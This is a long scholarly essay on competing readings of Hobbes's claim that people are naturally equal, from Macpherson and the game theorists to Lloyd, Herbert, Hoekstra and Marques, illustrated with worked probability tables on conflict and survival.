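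Hobbes's account of natural freedom supports the same conclusion. When he says in *Leviathan* that "all men equally, are by Nature Free", he means that nobody is yet anyone's subject. As Hoekstra notes, he can hardly mean that people face the same physical obstacles, because someone who lives among mountains and streams faces more of them than someone on a plain. People can be exactly equal in their freedom from subjection and still be very unequal in strength.

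In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes gives everyone a right to enjoy all things "he will and can". If "can" limits the right, a strong man has a right to more than a weak one, and right depends on power. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes is unclear about this. But Hobbes may only mean that people can't use a right without the means to do so, which he says elsewhere in the same chapter.

Lloyd (2021), in *Interpreting Hobbes's Moral Theory*, derives the right to do what one sincerely believes necessary to stay alive from reciprocity, rather than assuming it or inferring it from equal power. Reciprocity is the rule that people should not do what they would blame others for doing. Each person would think it unreasonable to be blamed for acting on such a belief. To be consistent, they have to allow everyone else to do the same, so everyone has the right.

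Lloyd's derivation explains why the right covers only what people think they need to survive, since we blame people who seriously harm us for a trivial gain. But Hobbes argues for the right before he introduces any law of nature, and he does not present it as a consequence of reciprocity. He comes closest when he argues that if another man may judge my danger, I may judge his.

Hoekstra's account fits the texts best, though Lloyd may have given the better justification. On either account, people could have equal rights no matter how unequal their powers were. Macpherson is therefore probably wrong about this step, but the factual reading doesn't depend on that step. Someone can hold that Hobbes asserts equality as a fact and uses it only to explain why people fight and why they want peace.

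### What equality does in a strategic model

Philosophers have tested that explanation with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Three influential reconstructions are David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) and Gregory Kavka's *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986). In 3:16 AM's *Decriminalising Hobbes*, Lloyd recalls Kavka saying that her Hobbes was probably the historical one, but that his own was more interesting because it applied better to current events. For a reconstruction like his, what follows if people are equal matters more than whether Hobbes believed they were.

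A simple example shows how equal people must be for such an argument to work. Suppose each of two neighbours values winning a fight and taking both farms at 100, living in peace at 60, and dying at 0. Striking first raises a man's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The table gives the average value of each outcome, first for two evenly matched men, then for a pair in which the stronger would win three open fights in four.

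| What happens | Either of two equals | The stronger man | The weaker man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He strikes first | 70 | 95 | 45 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both attack at once | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| The other strikes first | 30 | 55 | 5 |

The two equals are in a prisoner's dilemma because each man does better by attacking, whether the other holds back (70 instead of 60) or attacks (50 instead of 30). With these values, both men face this dilemma only if each has less than a 60 per cent chance of winning an open fight.

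The stronger man in the table has no such dilemma, because fighting is worth 75 to him and peace only 60. The unequal neighbours still go to war. The stronger man attacks because he expects to win, and the weaker man attacks because waiting to be attacked would be even worse. In this example, people fight whether or not they are equal, but only when they are nearly equal do both have a reason to want peace.

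The stronger man's preference changes if he has to keep fighting. If he must win two such fights before he can enjoy his gains, his chance of surviving both is 9 in 16, so fighting is worth about 56 to him and he would prefer peace. A man with a 99 in 100 chance of winning each fight would prefer peace only if he expected more than fifty fights. Repeated danger can therefore give even a very strong man a reason to want peace, as long as his victories do not make him safer.

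Gauthier presents the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, so his argument works only if people are equal enough that each expects to do better from mutual restraint than from continued war. They could expect this because they are close to equal, or because the war is long and dangerous enough to make up for a difference in strength.

Gauthier also suggests that nuclear weapons make states more like the people in Hobbes's state of nature, because the states that have them can destroy one another. Macpherson had ended his book with a similar thought, writing of a "new equality of insecurity" created by twentieth-century technology, in a passage that Blogcritics reprints. Both examples suggest that technology can affect how equally vulnerable people are even if their natural abilities stay the same.

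Kavka divides people into dominators, who want power over others for its own sake, and moderates, who only want enough to be safe and comfortable. Since moderates can't reliably tell who the dominators are, they have reason to strike first too. This argument requires people to be equal enough that everyone is vulnerable and nobody can expect to dominate the rest for good. It also requires the separate assumption that striking first gives an advantage. In the example above, a man who expects an attack does better by attacking at any odds, but only because of the extra 20 points. Even if people were perfectly equal, moderates could rely on defence instead of striking first if defence were easier than attack.

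Hampton thinks that rational people who dealt with one another repeatedly would often see that cooperation pays, and she attributes the war largely to shortsightedness. She treats choosing a sovereign as a coordination problem, in which people care more about having some ruler than about having a particular one. Ambitious leaders can solve it by attracting followers with offers of protection and using them against people who stay out. Her account needs much less equality than Gauthier's, because it requires only that nobody can rule without help. Moderate inequality might even help, since people could more easily agree on a leader who stands out.

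The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether Hobbes's war comes from shortsightedness, from a trap that catches even rational people, or from passions such as pride and envy. The answer affects how much equality his argument needs. The trap requires everyone to prefer peace to war, which in turn requires either near-equality or repeated danger. If the war comes from pride, a few people who overrate themselves might be enough to start it, however unequal people are.

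### Equality by stipulation

In *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2009), Lloyd suggests that Hobbes himself treated equality as a modelling assumption that excludes natural rulers from the state of nature.

Hobbes might assume equality because he wants to know whether people in the state of nature would have good reason to accept a common judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that state as a condition of "perfectly private judgment". If some people were so superior that everyone else obeyed them, there would already be a common judge, and the question would not arise.

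A physics student can work out how fast a ball would roll down a frictionless slope without claiming that real slopes have no friction. If Hobbes assumes equality in the same way, Peleau's sick man and Clarendon's Tamerlane do not refute him. He can also allow people to differ in wit or strength, as long as these differences don't lead some to obey others.

However, people without rulers aren't necessarily equal in power. A man who robs his neighbours every week has great power over them, but for Hobbes he doesn't become their ruler until they promise to obey him. To conclude that people without rulers must be roughly equal, Lloyd has to add that people usually submit to someone much stronger. Hobbes believed this, as his account of conquest shows, but it is a factual claim about how people respond to inequality, and the stipulation of equality relies on it.

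The dispute between Macpherson and Berlin bears on this reading. Macpherson also treats the state of nature as a logical device, which Hobbes reached by imagining his contemporaries without law, and he calls its equality artificial. Berlin agrees that it is a device but points out that something reached by abstraction may also exist. Hobbes did say that some American peoples lived in this condition. Similarly, Hobbes could need equality for his model and also believe that people are equal, and chapter 13 of *Leviathan* suggests that he did. Lloyd explains well why Hobbes needed the assumption, but this does not show that he only assumed it.

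Her later argument for the laws of nature also depends on what people can do to one another. She says that whatever someone wants, he must also want conditions in which others do not keep getting in his way. He will therefore demand that they obey the laws of nature, and by reciprocity he must obey them too. This argument requires less than common vulnerability, because a person could burn the crops of someone he could never kill. But a man whom nobody could obstruct might not need to demand anything of others.

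### A Hobbes without norms

In the same year as Lloyd's book, Gary Herbert (2009), in *The Non-Normative Nature of Hobbesian Natural Law*, denied that Hobbes was offering a theory of what people morally ought to do. He thinks Hobbes regarded natural right as a hypothesis about human nature that observation could confirm. The laws of nature would then be principles of consistent self-interest, based on Hobbes's physics and psychology.

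If Herbert is right, the objection about "is" and "ought" no longer applies, because Hobbes does not draw a moral conclusion. On his reading, the claim that people have an equal right to preserve themselves describes how they all behave. Hobbes sometimes writes this way, as when he says in *De Cive* that people avoid death by an impulse like the one that makes a stone fall. The ninth law would be advice that people who want peace will not get it if they insist on being superior.

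Herbert's reading fits less well with Hobbes's description of a right as a "blameless liberty", because observing that people defend themselves does not show that they are blameless. Lloyd also points out that Hobbes knew of people who valued something more than staying alive, including religious martyrs and gentlemen who fought duels. They are counterexamples to the hypothesis that everyone always puts survival first, but not to the weaker hypothesis that people have a strong general tendency to do so. The weaker hypothesis would still explain why most people want peace, but it would not give a man who preferred to die in a duel any reason to want it.

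### What would falsify each version

Strauss and Bertman could fall back on the claim that Hobbes's evidence for equality was new. That claim would be false if even one earlier writer had based equality on people's power to kill one another.

Peleau's sick man refutes the factual premise that everyone is equally vulnerable, but only someone with irresistible power would refute the weaker premise that everyone is vulnerable. Macpherson's version is easier to refute than the weaker premise because it requires people to recognise an equality that matters more than their differences. He thought class differences had already ruled out equal insecurity. His substitute, equal subjection to the market, stopped working once people no longer thought the market inevitable. In another passage that Blogcritics reprints, he doubts that any new idea of equality could win enough acceptance to replace it.

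Gauthier's dilemma would disappear for anyone who could expect to do better from a long war than from peace, even if he remained in some danger. Kavka's argument would fail if one dominator could make his victory last. It would also fail if striking first stopped being an advantage, which could happen without any change in how equal people are. Hampton's account would fail if even one person could rule without helpers, since he would not need anyone to choose him or fight for him.

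No fact about human abilities could make a stipulation false. But Lloyd's reading would be wrong about Hobbes if Hobbes offered equality as a conclusion from evidence, as his four arguments in chapter 13 suggest he did. The stipulation would also be of little use if people without a government always had natural rulers, because the condition it describes would never occur. Herbert's version depends less on equality than on motives. It would fail if people commonly preferred death to dishonour, and Hobbes himself says in *De Cive* that most men would rather lose their lives than suffer reproach.

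## Equality as a requirement of peace, 1983 to 2013

Strauss, Macpherson and the game theorists based their accounts of equality mainly on chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. Other readers have given more weight to the ninth law of nature in chapter 15.

Joel Kidder's *Acknowledgements of Equals* (1983) discusses Hobbes's law that people must acknowledge one another as equals by nature. Kidder argued that the social contract loses its basis if some people are naturally superior, because the superior would have nothing to gain by giving up their natural right. Gayne Nerney's *The Hobbesian argument for human equality* (1986) returned to Hobbes's case for equality itself.

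Some readers also doubted that Hobbes meant what he said in chapter 13. Gary Herbert, in *Thomas Hobbes's Counterfeit Equality* (1976), thought the reasoning plainly unsound and took it as a prudential argument, meant to frighten citizens into seeing why they need a government. In 2009 Marques argued that Hobbes agreed with Aristotle that people are naturally unequal in mind, but used the ninth law rhetorically to play this down so that the state would be stable. On this account, a quicker mind helps a man little in the state of nature but could give him a large advantage once a government protects what he achieves.

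Hoekstra made the fullest case for the normative reading in 2013. He argues that Hobbes neither believed people to be equal in power nor needed them to be.

### Hobbes's evidence that people are unequal

When Peleau objected that people differ in strength, experience, reason and passion, Hoekstra points out, he could have quoted Hobbes in support.

Hobbes writes that "men differ much in constitution of body", and he thinks these physical differences lead to different appetites and wits. Experience depends partly on age, and Hobbes says that, other things being equal, old men are better than young ones at guessing what will happen. But someone with a quick imagination notices more in the same time, so people of the same age can differ in how much experience they have, and they differ even more in what they have experience of. According to his biographer John Aubrey, Hobbes would rather have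 taken medicine from an old woman who had sat at many sickbeds than from the most learned physician without experience.

Hobbes also says that foolishness is the fault of nature alone, and he devotes a chapter of *The Elements of Law* to why some people have better judgement or a livelier imagination than others. Passions make a difference too, since a curious person learns more than an incurious one, and courage or timidity affects how someone fares in a fight. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that some people are so harsh and stubborn by nature that others must keep them out of society or expel them.

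Some of these differences follow a pattern. On Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes thought that adults are stronger than children, that men are more likely to subdue women than women are to subdue men, and that the old are more prudent than the young. These patterns are very different from Aristotle's division between natural masters and natural slaves, but they mean that certain kinds of people will do better on average.

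Not all of this is evidence of natural inequality. Marques notes that Hobbes, in chapter 8 of *Leviathan*, traces differences of wit to differences in the passions, which depend on habit and education as well as on the body. A defender of the factual reading can also accept most of it, because Hobbes says in chapter 13 only that the differences between people are not "so considerable" as to entitle anyone to more. Differences too small to affect who lives and who dies would hardly matter to his argument.

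### The odds of survival

Hoekstra considers Hobbes's argument in *The Elements of Law* the most compelling one for equality of power. He finds three claims in it: nobody is too strong to be resisted, the weaker can still kill the stronger, and someone with a winning advantage can't be sure of it before the fight. All three could be true even if some people were much more likely to win than others.

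Hoekstra gives Alpha a 6 in 10 chance of killing Gamma, and Gamma a 4 in 10 chance of killing Alpha, to argue that even a modest difference matters. He keeps the odds close because Hobbes says that adults differ little in strength or knowledge.

Suppose Alpha has to fight five opponents like Gamma, Gamma has to fight five like Alpha, and every fight ends in a death. Alpha's chance of surviving all five fights is 0.6 to the power 5, or about 8 per cent. Gamma's is 0.4 to the power 5, or about 1 per cent. A small advantage in each fight therefore makes Alpha nearly eight times as likely to survive the series, but she will still very probably die.

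Someone might object that people in the state of nature rarely meet the same opponent twice, so they never learn who is stronger and no pattern of dominance develops. Hoekstra answers that Hobbes allows for repeated dealings, and that people also acquire reputations and can learn what a neighbour is capable of by watching him fight someone else. This is reasonable, though it fits a little awkwardly with his 2007 essay, where he explained the failure of cooperation by noting that a first meeting may well be the last. The two claims may be compatible, since onlookers can learn from a fight even if it kills the loser.

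In the second version of the example, Alpha's risk of dying in each fight is only 1 in 10. If she fights once a day, her chance of still being alive drops below half on the seventh day, from 53 per cent to 48.

The same calculation works for any risk.

| Risk of death in each fight | Fights until she is more likely dead than alive | At one fight a day | At one fight a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
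| 4 in 10 | 2 | 2 days | 2 months |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 1 week | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | Almost 2 years | Almost 58 years |
| Zero | Never | Never | Never |

A person with only a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying in each fight is far stronger than her opponents, but if she fights every day she will probably die within two years. If she fights once a month, she has about an even chance of living as long as she would have in peace. Her reason to want a government therefore depends on how often people fight as well as on how strong she is, unless her risk is zero.

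The table also assumes that the risk stays the same, and Hoekstra himself gives a reason to doubt this. Someone who is naturally stronger and determined to exploit that strength will tend to become less vulnerable over time, since, as Hobbes says, a reputation for power attracts followers. Suppose Alpha's risk starts at 1 in 10 and halves after every victory. Her chance of surviving any number of fights then never falls below about 81 per cent. She might well accept that risk if she expected to end up ruling her neighbours. So repeated fighting gives the strong a good reason to seek peace only if winning leaves them nearly as exposed as before.

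### If death were infinitely bad

Alpha and Gamma could still be equal despite these odds. Hoekstra suggests that Hobbes, who calls killing the greatest thing one person can do to another, might be treating death as infinitely bad. A 1 in 10 chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad, and so is a 9 in 10 chance. Alpha and Gamma would then face equally bad prospects and be equals for practical purposes.

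But this argument would make almost everyone equal to everyone else, under government as well as outside it. A king's footman might poison him, or his chambermaid might stab him in his sleep. If any chance of death is infinitely bad, the king is no better off than his servants, even though he commands battalions. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes would accept this and say that the king is naturally his servants' equal and superior to them only by artifice.

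That reply may explain the king's status, but it leaves a more serious problem. A sovereign can make murder much rarer but can't prevent it altogether. If every risk of death is infinitely bad, which is the assumption that makes Alpha and Gamma equal, then life under a sovereign is infinitely bad too, and nobody has any reason to prefer it to the state of nature.

People also do not treat death as infinitely bad. Hoekstra observes that many will cross a busy road for sweeter fruit on the other side. Hobbes knew this. He says that people want "commodious living" and not just survival, that they sometimes risk their lives for pleasure, and that some would rather die than be dishonoured.

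Hobbes's case for government holds even if death is only very bad, because a 52 per cent chance of dying within a week would still be a good enough reason to want to leave the state of nature.

### A shared preference for government

Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes's arguments do not establish that people are equal in power. They show that people can't expect to survive a long run of violent encounters and would therefore rationally prefer to live in a commonwealth if they could have one. This shared preference justifies government, and it requires that everyone be vulnerable, but not equally so.

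In Hoekstra's view, people can also make the covenant that founds a commonwealth by institution without being natural equals, though readers commonly suppose otherwise. They only have to prefer a commonwealth to the alternative and be willing to do what it takes to set one up.

But people who all want a commonwealth may still disagree about its terms. Alpha can hold out for longer than Gamma, so she might demand a larger share as a condition of joining, and Gamma has a reason to accept because he is in greater danger. Hoekstra concedes in a note that the mere absence of extreme inequality does not directly justify acknowledging people as equals. To explain why Alpha should offer Gamma equal terms, Hoekstra has to appeal to what people are willing to put up with instead of what they can do to one another.

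### What it means to acknowledge an equal

Hobbes thinks most people have a high opinion of themselves, and Hoekstra explains why this leads to conflict. Everyone at a table can be right in saying "I am hungry", but they can't all be right in saying "I am better than the rest of you", and each person who says it insults all the others.

Real equality would therefore not be enough for peace, because people who are equal will still fight if some believe they are superior. So Hobbes also had to address pride. He named *Leviathan* after the sea monster that God, in the Book of Job, calls "King of the Proud".

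One remedy is to persuade proud people that they are wrong about themselves. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes tries this, especially with the nobility, and wants nobles to see their superiority as something to use in serving the commonwealth. But Hobbes knew that persuasion would not work on everyone. The other remedy is to get people to acknowledge others as equals, whatever they privately think.

Much depends on the meaning of "acknowledge", for which Hobbes's Latin verb is *agnoscere*. Hoekstra contrasts it with *cognoscere*, which means to perceive that something is the case. To *agnoscere* something is to recognise it, admit it or accept it as one's own. In Roman law, the verb could mean taking on a legal duty, as opposed to repudiating one. A man could *agnoscere* a son by admitting that a child was his, or by adopting a child who was not.

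Theologians used the same distinction. Augustine held that knowledge of God is not enough for salvation, because it involves no act of will. Erasmus, commenting on Paul's Letter to the Romans, says that the people Paul condemns did know God but refused to acknowledge him. He compares them to an ungrateful man who knows someone has done him a kindness but pretends to owe nothing.

The theological examples don't show that anyone can acknowledge an equality that doesn't exist, because the people in them acknowledge something they already know to be true. Hoekstra replies that acknowledgement need not rest on knowledge. In his best example, a man who adopts a boy takes on the duties of a father without lying about the boy's birth. Someone can similarly treat a stranger as one of the family.

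This explains how Alpha could know that she is stronger than Gamma and still acknowledge Gamma as an equal. On Hoekstra's account, the acknowledgement creates an equality that did not exist before, and so gives Gamma a reason to make peace.

However, the ninth law requires people to acknowledge one another as equals *by nature*. Adoption makes a boy someone's legal son, but a father who declared that his adopted son was his by birth would be saying something false. If the ninth law requires Alpha to say that Gamma is naturally her equal, treating him well may not be enough to obey it.

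### Why Hobbes might call people equal

Hoekstra himself raises the difficulty of a proud man who insists on knowing whether you regard him as naturally your equal. If you tell him that he is your inferior but you are treating him well to keep him quiet, the good treatment will fail. Hobbes would apparently require you to call the man your equal even if you believed otherwise, because Hobbes puts the duty to seek peace above any duty to tell the truth.

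Hobbes's own statements about equality might have the same purpose. Hoekstra considers several reasons Hobbes might have had for writing that people are equal.

The most obvious explanation is that Hobbes is telling a noble lie, Plato's term for a false story that citizens should believe for their own good. Hobbes does think that people may have a duty to say something false or keep quiet about something true. Hoekstra doesn't rule this explanation out, but he wants to see whether a less drastic one is enough.

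Another possibility is that Hobbes is offering a wager like that of the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that it is worth believing in God because the possible reward is so great. Hobbes might be encouraging readers to make themselves believe in equality because they stand to gain so much from peace. But he didn't think people could choose what to believe. In *Leviathan* he writes that "Beleef, and Unbeleef never follow mens Commands", which presumably includes commands people give themselves.

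Hobbes may instead have meant equality as a rough generalisation. He often says that people try to preserve themselves, though he knows of many who don't. He means that anyone making plans or laws should expect people to try to preserve themselves. Likewise, it might be sensible to assume that the people one meets are roughly one's equals. Hoekstra objects that this reading is considerably weaker than some of Hobbes's statements, and that it gives no guidance when someone is plainly an exception.

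He does find the idea useful for showing that the stakes can affect what people take for granted. A reader sitting in a chair assumes he won't topple forward, but may be less sure when reading the same page at the edge of a cliff. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that people may adopt a presumption partly because of its moral or social effects. Courts do this when they presume that a defendant is innocent. A presumption of equality could be reasonable in the same way, since wrongly treating an equal as an inferior may start a fight.

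Hoekstra favours reading "you are my equal" as a "peace claim", not a truth claim. Hobbes recognised that some sentences look like statements of fact but serve another purpose. In his view, people who say that God is omniscient are offering praise, because they can't know whether it is true. Hoekstra's everyday example is "nice to meet you", which he says can succeed as a greeting even if the other person isn't convinced that the speaker means it, but usually fails if there is reason to think it a lie.

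Hobbes seems to give his readers such a reason, because he explains in print that people must call one another equal whether they are or not. A commoner who has read chapter 15 knows that a lord obeying the ninth law would call him an equal in any case, so he learns nothing about the lord's opinion of him. That may not matter, since a handshake shows that people are willing to be civil even though everyone knows that custom requires it. The lord's words would be more convincing if he also gave up something he could have kept.

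### The imperative and the indicative

Hoekstra's main thesis is that Hobbes calls people natural equals in his books because he believes peace requires everyone to acknowledge everyone else as a natural equal. In Hoekstra's words, "the imperative grounds the indicative", meaning that the command "Acknowledge people as equals" is the basis for the statement "People are equal by nature". This reverses the standard reading, defended by Goldschmidt, on which people must acknowledge that they are equal because they are.

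One objection is that Hobbes says people are equal two chapters before he tells them to acknowledge it. Hoekstra answers that the laws of nature already apply in the state of nature, so chapter 13 describes people who have a duty to admit equality. Hobbes also says in the preface to *De Cive* that political events led him to present his philosophy out of its logical order. In *The Elements of Law*, the requirement comes first, since apart from a heading, Hobbes does not say that people are equal until near the end of the chapter.

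Hoekstra also holds, as a general principle of interpretation, that readers should reconsider why an author says something if the author also thinks everyone ought to say it whether or not it is true. They have more reason to do so if the author gives poor arguments for it, as Hobbes does in chapter 13. Hoekstra believes that on at least one other, more basic question, Hobbes's political theory forbade him to reveal what he thought.

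The principle is sound, but it gives readers only a reason to look again. A teacher might think that her pupils should call one another's drawings good, whether or not they are. If she then calls a drawing good, we learn little about the drawing. But if she also points out how well the pupil has drawn the hands, she seems to be giving her own opinion. Chapter 13 is closer to this second case, because Hobbes gives reasons there and answers a doubt.

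Hoekstra can reply that the arguments are part of Hobbes's attempt to persuade proud readers that they are less superior than they think. That is plausible, but an argument persuades people only by making its conclusion seem true, whereas a polite phrase like "Nice to meet you" can work without anyone believing it. If Hobbes offered these arguments without accepting their conclusion, he was doing something closer to telling a noble lie than to being polite.

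Hobbes may instead have accepted a weaker conclusion. Hoekstra himself says that, whatever inequalities Hobbes admits, he insists that people are closer to equality than they like to think. Someone could honestly argue for that and then, for the sake of peace, state it more strongly than the evidence allows. On this view, the imperative explains why Hobbes writes "equal" when "less unequal than you suppose" would have been more accurate, but he still needed facts to conclude that people were anywhere near equal.

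### What people owe to those they call equals

Hoekstra argues that Hobbes's politics of acknowledging equality requires more than good manners, beginning with equal benefits. Hobbes also says that the rules about fair judges, common use and drawing lots all follow from the need to acknowledge equality. In one passage of *De Cive*, he treats equity as containing all the other laws of nature.

Hobbes distinguishes the justice of actions from the justice of persons, which concerns their character and intentions. Acknowledging equality requires only just actions, so a lord who despises his neighbours can obey the ninth law of nature if he treats them as equals and keeps his contempt to himself.

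Hoekstra thinks there may be a lesson here for modern politics. A society in which everyone sincerely believes in everyone else's equal worth may be out of reach, and the practical need to treat people as equals could be a firmer foundation because it doesn't depend on changing anyone's beliefs. But that need exists because people will make trouble if others look down on them. The proud would have no such reason to treat a group as equals if it were too weak or too resigned to make trouble, whereas a sincere belief in equal worth would protect that group too.

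Hobbes also thought that peace requires inequality. Without a sovereign far more powerful than any subject, people who acknowledge one another as equals will eventually fight. He compares subjects in the sovereign's presence to stars in the presence of the sun. Hoekstra concludes that people may be more equally vulnerable under government than in the state of nature. Once the law protects everyone, a strong man and a weak one are both fairly safe from their neighbours, and the sovereign could easily crush either.

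### How much inequality the argument can survive

Hoekstra denies that Hobbes needs equality, but he still thinks the facts matter. He says Hobbes's argument depends on there being no natural inequalities that are at once "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest".

Alpha's advantage is not overwhelming when she has a 1 in 10 risk of dying, because she still has good reason to want peace. At 1 in 1,000 her reason is weaker and depends on how often she has to fight, and at zero she no longer has that reason. Hoekstra does not say where an inequality becomes overwhelming, and judging by these numbers, there is probably no single point where it does.

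"Manifest" means that people can see the inequality. If nobody knows how strong Alpha is, her neighbours will keep thinking themselves her equals and refusing to submit. This protects the argument only temporarily, since a few easy victories would make her strength obvious. And if she were invulnerable, she would not need peace, whether or not anyone else knew it.

"Widespread" is the hardest of the three to interpret. Hoekstra says in the next sentence that the need for agreement arises only if *all* are vulnerable to death at the hands of others. A single person with irresistible power might seem too rare an exception to make inequality widespread, but the two sentences are consistent if an inequality counts as widespread when it puts many people at a disadvantage. One invulnerable man would then defeat the argument, because everyone else would be at his mercy, but a few people helpless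 through illness would not, because the rest would still need to reach agreement with one another.

Hoekstra limits the condition to natural inequalities, but his reason for it also applies to other inequalities. A man made invulnerable by walls and loyal guards has as little need to come to terms with his neighbours as one made invulnerable by his own strength. Hoekstra recognises that people in the state of nature form groups, and that Hobbes could not have believed all groups were equal.

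Extreme inequality would also affect the second half of the argument, about what terms people will accept. Alpha has to offer Gamma equal terms because Gamma would otherwise refuse to make peace. Gamma may keep refusing even when his chances are poor, since people overrate themselves and some prefer death to dishonour. But if he is sure to lose, he is more likely to promise obedience in return for his life, like Hobbes's defeated soldier. So even on the normative reading, Hobbes relies on the facts that nobody is invulnerable to everyone else and that people who think themselves equal will not accept less than equal terms.

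Where the stronger side does win, Hoekstra expects peace to come through commonwealth by acquisition, in which the stronger gain control over the weaker. He thinks Hobbes believed that peace generally arises this way. But he adds that unequal people can escape conflict in this way only if they acknowledge natural equality, which is puzzling, because a conqueror seems to have no need to call his captives equals. Hoekstra may mean that the conqueror should base his authority on their promise to obey him and not on a claim to be a better kind of man. That would be prudent advice for a conqueror who has to live among people who could still kill him in his sleep, though one who was safe from them even then could ignore it.

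## Objections and later readings, 2013 to 2026

### Whether Hobbes had already shown equality

Hobbes's wording is an obvious difficulty for the normative reading. When he introduces the ninth law of nature in *Leviathan*, he says that all men are equal in the state of nature, "as has been shewn before". Someone who calls people equal because peace requires it would not normally claim to have shown that they are. Hobbes also argues for equality in Chapter 13, before he introduces any law of nature.

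Hoekstra answers that the laws of nature already apply in the state of nature, and that Hobbes did not always present his ideas in their logical order. This may explain the order of the chapters, but it doesn't explain the word "shewn". The Latin edition supports Hoekstra better, because Hobbes dropped the claim there. Marques also notes, citing a French translation, that the ninth law in the Latin is simply that men are by nature equal to one another. Read literally, this isn't a law, because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. Hobbes presumably meant that people should treat one another as equals. If so, he wrote "men are equal by nature" at least once to tell people how to behave, which is what Hoekstra thinks he was doing in chapter 13. But in the Latin, Hobbes shows readers how to take the statement by calling it a law, and he gives them no such hint in chapter 13.

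Yoshimi Izukura gives a different answer in *Hobbes on Human Equality*, a Japanese article from 2017 or later. Hobbes distinguished analysis, which works back from something to its principles, from synthesis, which works forward from principles to their consequences. Izukura thinks Hobbes merged an argument of each kind in his account of the state of nature. The analysis starts from an imagined war of everyone against everyone and works out what people would need for peace. The synthesis starts from human nature and leads to war. On this reading, people discover their equality at the end of the analysis, and the synthesis begins from it.

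On Izukura's account, Hobbes had shown by chapter 15 that anyone who imagined being in such a war would have to admit that others were his equals. This fits the word "shewn" better than Hoekstra's answer does. But in chapter 13 Hobbes starts with equality and says that it leads to equal hope and then to enmity, so Izukura has to suppose that Hobbes presented the steps in a misleading order.

Izukura supposes this because Hobbes otherwise seems to contradict himself. Hobbes says that natural equality causes war, but also that equal rights are a condition of peace. He says that people fight because they know they are equal, but he also blames vain people who refuse to admit it. He says in one place that conflict arises because people want the same things, and in another because they want different things. These tensions are less serious than they look, because equal power can cause a war that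 equal rights help to end, and a population can contain both modest and vain people. They are hardly enough to show that Hobbes meant his argument to run the other way.

### Whether the argument is circular

Hobbes derives the war, and so the laws of nature, from human equality. Marques's puzzle was that the ninth of those laws seems to prove the same equality. He thinks it doesn't help to reply that Hobbes first establishes that people are equal and later tells them to recognise it, because the argument for war already requires them to recognise it. In his reconstruction, people strike first because each knows that the others are as capable as he is and have reasoned their way to the same plan.

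The circle is tighter on Hoekstra's reading. Suppose Hobbes calls people equal because the ninth law requires it. The ninth law exists because people need peace, and they need peace because equality leads to war. The claim that they are equal then ends up supporting itself. The best way out is to derive the war from something other than equality:

1. Nobody is safe from everybody else, and most people overrate themselves.
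2. Without a government they will therefore end up at war, and they will have reason to want peace.
3. People who think themselves equal will not make peace on unequal terms.
4. Everyone should therefore acknowledge everyone else as an equal.
5. Hobbes follows this rule himself when he writes that people are equal.

None of the first four steps depends on the fifth, so the argument is not circular. But the first and third steps are factual claims, and the reply works only if they are true.

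Marques avoids the circle by applying the two claims of equality to different situations, because he thinks small differences in foresight matter little until there is a government. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern in Marques's diagrams of how well people do.

| Person | State of nature | Commonwealth | Slave-owning society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most able | 10 | 60 | 80 |
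| Middling | 9 | 35 | 40 |
| Least able | 8 | 20 | 3 |

Everyone does better in the commonwealth than in the state of nature, but the most able person gains most and would lose most if it collapsed. On Marques's account, a proud man has forgotten this and credits his success to his own talents. Under the ninth law, he must profess in public, firmly and convincingly, that people are naturally equal, which is a small demand compared with what he has gained.

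In the slave-owning society, the least able person is worse off than he would be with no government, so he has good reason to want that society to fall. Marques thinks this is why Hobbes objected so strongly to Aristotle's defence of slavery. His example is Sparta, which had to use force to control its helots, a large population of serfs.

This explains well why successful people should go on obeying the ninth law once they have a government, but it is less convincing as an account of what Hobbes wrote. He bases the law on the fact that people who think themselves equal "will not enter into conditions of Peace, but upon Equall terms". Those people are still making peace, so the most able have not yet gained anything from it.

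Marques also suggests that Hobbes may have left a hint that he privately agreed with Aristotle. Hobbes attacks Aristotle for ranking men by their philosophy, when Aristotle had ranked them by their practical foresight. Marques is tempted to read this as a deliberate mistake for careful readers to notice. But Hobbes may just have been unfair to an opponent he disliked.

### Why the strong should grant equality

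Marques asks why people who really are superior should want peace with those who are no threat to them. He says that someone plainly out of danger could exploit others as humans exploit animals without breaking any law of nature. Hoekstra in effect accepts this when he says that the argument fails if natural inequality is overwhelming, widespread and manifest.

The best reply is that strong people are rarely so safe, because those they look down on are numerous. In *Hobbes against hate speech*, Bejan (2022) quotes the Latin *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says it is both wrong and dangerous to insult a man for his low status. If great men expect reverence because they are powerful, he asks, why shouldn't the common people have it too, "because they are many, and much more powerful"? In the English version, he explains the danger. Great men who go unpunished become insolent, people come to hate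 them for it, and those people try to pull them down even if doing so ruins the commonwealth.

A lord therefore has a reason to treat a peasant as his equal even if that peasant could never beat him in a fight. But the reason is only as strong as the peasants' ability to act together. The Spartans subjugated the helots for centuries, although the helots far outnumbered them. Doing so was a heavy burden, since the Spartans had to live as a permanent army, but they evidently thought it worthwhile.

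Under a government, the sovereign can give people a motive not to insult others by punishing those who do. Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to decide what signs of respect subjects must show one another, even in private meetings. He again argues that the sovereign should use this right to protect the weak because resentment could destroy the commonwealth. The sovereign's motive therefore also depends on what resentful people can do.

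### Whether pretence can keep the peace

A lord who calls a commoner his equal may not keep the peace if the commoner knows he says it only because he has to. Hobbes recognized the harm visible insincerity can do in chapter 12 of *Leviathan*, where he says that religious founders lose their reputation for sincerity when they show signs "that what they require other men to believe, is not believed by themselves". Marques ends his article with a similar worry, which he credits to Bento Prado Neto, that anyone who states the ninth law in full breaks it by admitting that some of the people he calls equals may not be equal.

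Hobbes did state the law in full, in print, but in its second branch he says only what follows *if* nature has made people unequal, and he doesn't say who the inferiors would be. A reader can accept this without feeling insulted. A servant would find that harder if his own lord explained the second branch to him.

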